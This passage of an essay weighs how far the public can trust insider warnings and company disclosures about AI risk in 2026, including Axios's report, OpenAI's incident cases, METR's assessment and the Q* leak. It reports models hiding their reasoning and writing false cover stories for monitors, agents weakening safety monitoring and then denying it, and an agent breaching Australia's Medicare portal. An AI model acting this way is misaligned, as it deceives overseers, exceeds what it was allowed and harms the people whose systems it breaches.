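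Some online commenters were cynical. 凤凰网 quotes one who wanted everyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That request is sensible and easy to meet, but disclosure wouldn't help much with the substance of their claims, since Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity and critics found other reasons to doubt him.

Two other employees who left earlier in the year gave warnings that differed greatly in detail. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Two days later Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising and the danger that ChatGPT would manipulate its users. Her concern was much narrower, and outsiders could test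 it once the advertisements appeared.

### The Axios report on unreleased models

The broadest insider account of the year, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), appeared on 24 November and drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Researchers had also seen the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

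It was easy to confirm that stronger models existed, because the companies had been demonstrating them publicly. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The claim about containment is also factual, but it came without a named test or a failure rate. An assessor with access to the models could investigate it, as could the Attorney General of California, who has already subpoenaed OpenAI, but a newspaper reader can't. Whether the models are too dangerous to release is a judgement, and Mills's sources disagreed about whether the problem was fixable.

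"Many employees" is vague as well. If two dozen sources all worked at Anthropic, they would be about half of one per cent of its staff. The claim may well be right, since sources can also describe their colleagues' views, but only a survey would show how common the view is. Some of the sources also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's observation that the most senior people worry most. Perhaps executives are afraid of the technology in general but too relaxed about their own company's models, or perhaps the two accounts describe different companies.

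OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. Neither company denied the main claim in its reply.

The article's most important news was probably that staff were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the companies. If that happened, outside researchers could no longer find faults by testing a released model. The public would then depend much more on employees and on any assessors the companies let in.

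### What came out by other routes

OpenAI itself published many of the year's most specific revelations. By 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to an October article in Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most of the incidents dated from May or June, so some had probably been secret for months. On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News. A company that wanted to hide all its problems would be unlikely to publish that.

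But OpenAI chose the cases, the wording and the dates. In November four non-profits sued five AI companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the number of such incidents under investigation at several companies grew from dozens to hundreds and then thousands. The plaintiffs want to stop the companies, so they have reason to choose the largest number, and most of the thousands may be trivial. Still, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its 19 cases were the worst, the strangest or just the ones it had finished investigating.

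When a company controls the timing of disclosure, the victim can go uninformed for months. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September, and news reports followed on 23 September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* in Information Age.

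The delay of about three months may have happened because OpenAI didn't notice the breach for most of that time, in which case its employees couldn't have warned anyone either. Or some employees may have known while the company was deciding what to do, and one of them might have told the Australian government much earlier, though without protection under SB 53.

People outside the companies detected some of the incidents, or at least had the evidence. According to the complaint, an AI model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the ABC News article cited in the complaint attributes the story to officials. Independent researchers had found the attack on RubyGems. An agent that acts on the outside world leaves traces in other people's records, which its developer can't redact. The public can learn from these records without relying on the developer or its staff, but only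 after the agent has acted outside the developer's systems.

Outside assessors can look earlier. On 5 November METR, working from Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. None of the insiders' public warnings were as precise. METR was assessing the situation in October, so the public waited only about a month. But Anthropic controlled the access and the redactions, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of documents they can't examine.

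Five days later Anthropic amended the filing for its stock-market listing. In it, the company said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It said it had based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Hubinger and Coxon had both talked about the danger of self-improving AI, but neither could commit the company to a position. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a filing, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to get such facts right.

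The same law also rewards companies for listing every conceivable danger, because a shareholder can't easily complain about a risk the company disclosed. The plaintiffs quote another passage from the filing, where Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The warning may be true, but lawyers put frightening sentences in the risk section of almost every filing, so this passage is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's managers think than the statement about the threshold.

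The table compares the seven disclosures.

| Disclosure | Speed | Detail | What outsiders can check | Company control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's posts, September | Same day as his resignation | Low | His job, and whether colleagues agree | Only through confidentiality duties |
| Robinson's essay, October | About three months after his main example | Moderate on culture, low on tests | His role, the launches, the example | Only through confidentiality duties |
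| Mills's report, November | Unknown, probably weeks | Moderate | That stronger models exist | A right of reply |
| OpenAI's 19 incident cases | Probably months for most | High | Little, unless the victim has records | Choice of cases, wording and dates |
| Medicare breach | About three months | Moderate | The government can examine its own portal | Largely over when the government found out |
| METR's assessment, November | About a month | High on conclusions, low on evidence | METR's reasoning, but little of the data | Access and redactions |
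| Anthropic's filing, November | Set by the date of its listing | Low on safety, high on finances | Regulators and courts can test it | Wording, within the limits of securities law |

Insiders were therefore the main source on what employees believe and argue about, but not on specific events or measurements. Companies had the least control over what insiders said, which makes it valuable even when it lacks detail. METR's report and OpenAI's cases had more detail because the companies had cooperated.

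The routes also overlap more than the table suggests. Employees collected the data that METR used and investigated the incidents that OpenAI published. Some of the reporters who revealed incidents may have had tips from staff. A company that expects a leak may publish first, in which case the insider who might have talked deserves some of the credit. Nobody has the information to divide the credit for 2026, and Dyck and colleagues had the same problem with secret tips to journalists in their fraud study.

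### How to weigh warnings that can't be checked

VandeHei and Allen called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but added that it seemed reckless not to take them seriously, because the people giving them have seen models the public hasn't. Both points are right, and an outsider can take account of both by asking how likely insiders would be to give the same warning if it were wrong.

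Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company can't contain its best model. If it can't, there might be an 80 per cent chance of an article in which two dozen employees say so. But a large company always has some worried employees, so there might be a 40 per cent chance of the same article even if the model were under control. On these invented numbers, the article should raise the outsider's estimate from 20 to about 33 per cent, which is well short of proof.

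A specific claim from one employee can be stronger evidence than vague concern from two dozen. For example, an employee might name the test, the date and the result, and the company might not dispute them. Such a report might appear half the time if the containment problem is real, but only 5 per cent of the time if it isn't, because the company could easily refute it. The estimated probability that the problem is real should then rise to about 71 per cent.

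The number of sources also matters less than it seems to. Two dozen people who read the same internal messages and eat lunch together aren't independent witnesses, and could all misunderstand the same alarming test. Agreement between people at different companies is better evidence, and so is agreement from somebody who would prefer the warning to be false.

Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether a company that takes it seriously should keep developing AI, and no leaked document would settle that. Hubinger also judged that current models were low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter. That is consistent with his 10 per cent figure, because his fear is about later models.

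Disputes about facts are different, because publishing more information could resolve them. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, argued that the type of information was crucial. He didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he wanted to know what could justify firing them. Without that detail, outsiders can only decide which party to trust.

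Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that suits them. This might explain some executives' speeches about how powerful their products will be, but it explains Hubinger's reply less well, because "we have no plan" does little to promote a company.

### The disputed letter about Q*

A 2023 case shows how a warning can be partly right and still mislead. On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. On 22 November Reuters reported that, before the dismissal, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Its two unnamed sources connected the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve some maths problems at the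 level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers did not respond to requests for comment.

The Verge published a contradictory account the same day. Its source, also unnamed, said the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. The public had no document to check either account against.

The project was real. Altman soon called the story an "unfortunate leak", and Reuters later reported that Q* had been renamed Strawberry. In September 2024 OpenAI released the resulting model, o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The sources were also right that the technique was important, since most leading models now use something like it. But no copy of the letter is known to be public, and the release of o1 didn't threaten humanity.

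The implied link to Altman's dismissal looks weakest of all. In a deposition that became public in 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who was on the board when Altman was dismissed, said he had sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The memo supports The Verge's account because it concerns Altman's conduct and not a discovery.

The article combined a fact about a project, an unconfirmed claim about a letter, and a frightening judgement about what the project meant, so readers would have been wrong to accept or reject the whole story. The Axios report of November 2026 has a similar mixture, although it has far more sources and includes replies from both companies. It may also turn out to be only partly right.

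### Whether worried staff should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Two years earlier he had endorsed the right-to-warn letter. The two positions are in tension, because the letter's system works only if people with concerns still work at the companies. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer kinds of AI, so he can offer an alternative and may have an interest in recruiting.

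The case for leaving depends on what safety staff achieve by staying. If they mostly make a reckless project look responsible, or help the company build more capable models faster, their departure would remove that appearance and slow the company down. A company that had trouble hiring safety researchers might also have to change its behaviour. OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how quickly a threat to leave can work, although they used it to bring Altman back. Seven hundred people made that threat together, which is very different from a few resigning one at a time.

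Leaving also makes it easier to speak. Coxon and Robinson could criticise their employers without worrying about their next performance review. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly. Robinson could describe how OpenAI prepared its launches up to this autumn, though he will soon know little more about its next model than any well-informed reader.

The main objection to Bengio's advice is that it would remove the people who can see what happens inside the companies. The effect could be large, because the people who leave over safety are probably the ones most likely to report a danger. Suppose ten employees know about an alarming test result. Five are very worried about safety, and each has an 18 per cent chance of reporting the result. The other five each have a 2 per cent chance. The chance that at least one reports it is about 66 per cent. If the five worried employees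 leave and the company replaces them with people like the other five, it falls to about 18 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and the objection is weaker if equity, contracts or fear of dismissal would stop the worried employees from reporting anything. An employee adds nothing to public knowledge by staying if they have seen a serious problem but haven't told anyone outside and don't intend to. The objection is stronger at a company where staff can criticise openly. Hubinger and Marks both agreed with Coxon publicly, under their own names, while working at Anthropic. The three researchers OpenAI fired say they were dismissed over contacts with outside organisations, and they would have less reason to recommend staying there.

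Employees who stay can also do things that the public never hears about. Somebody at OpenAI ran the tests that Astra failed, and if everyone who cared about those tests had left, the company might have run easier ones.

Some people have left AI developers and can still see what happens inside them. Beth Barnes, for example, went from OpenAI to METR. A worried researcher who moves to a similar organisation, or to a government evaluator, can keep using their expertise without depending on a developer for their salary. But there are far fewer of these jobs than jobs at AI companies.
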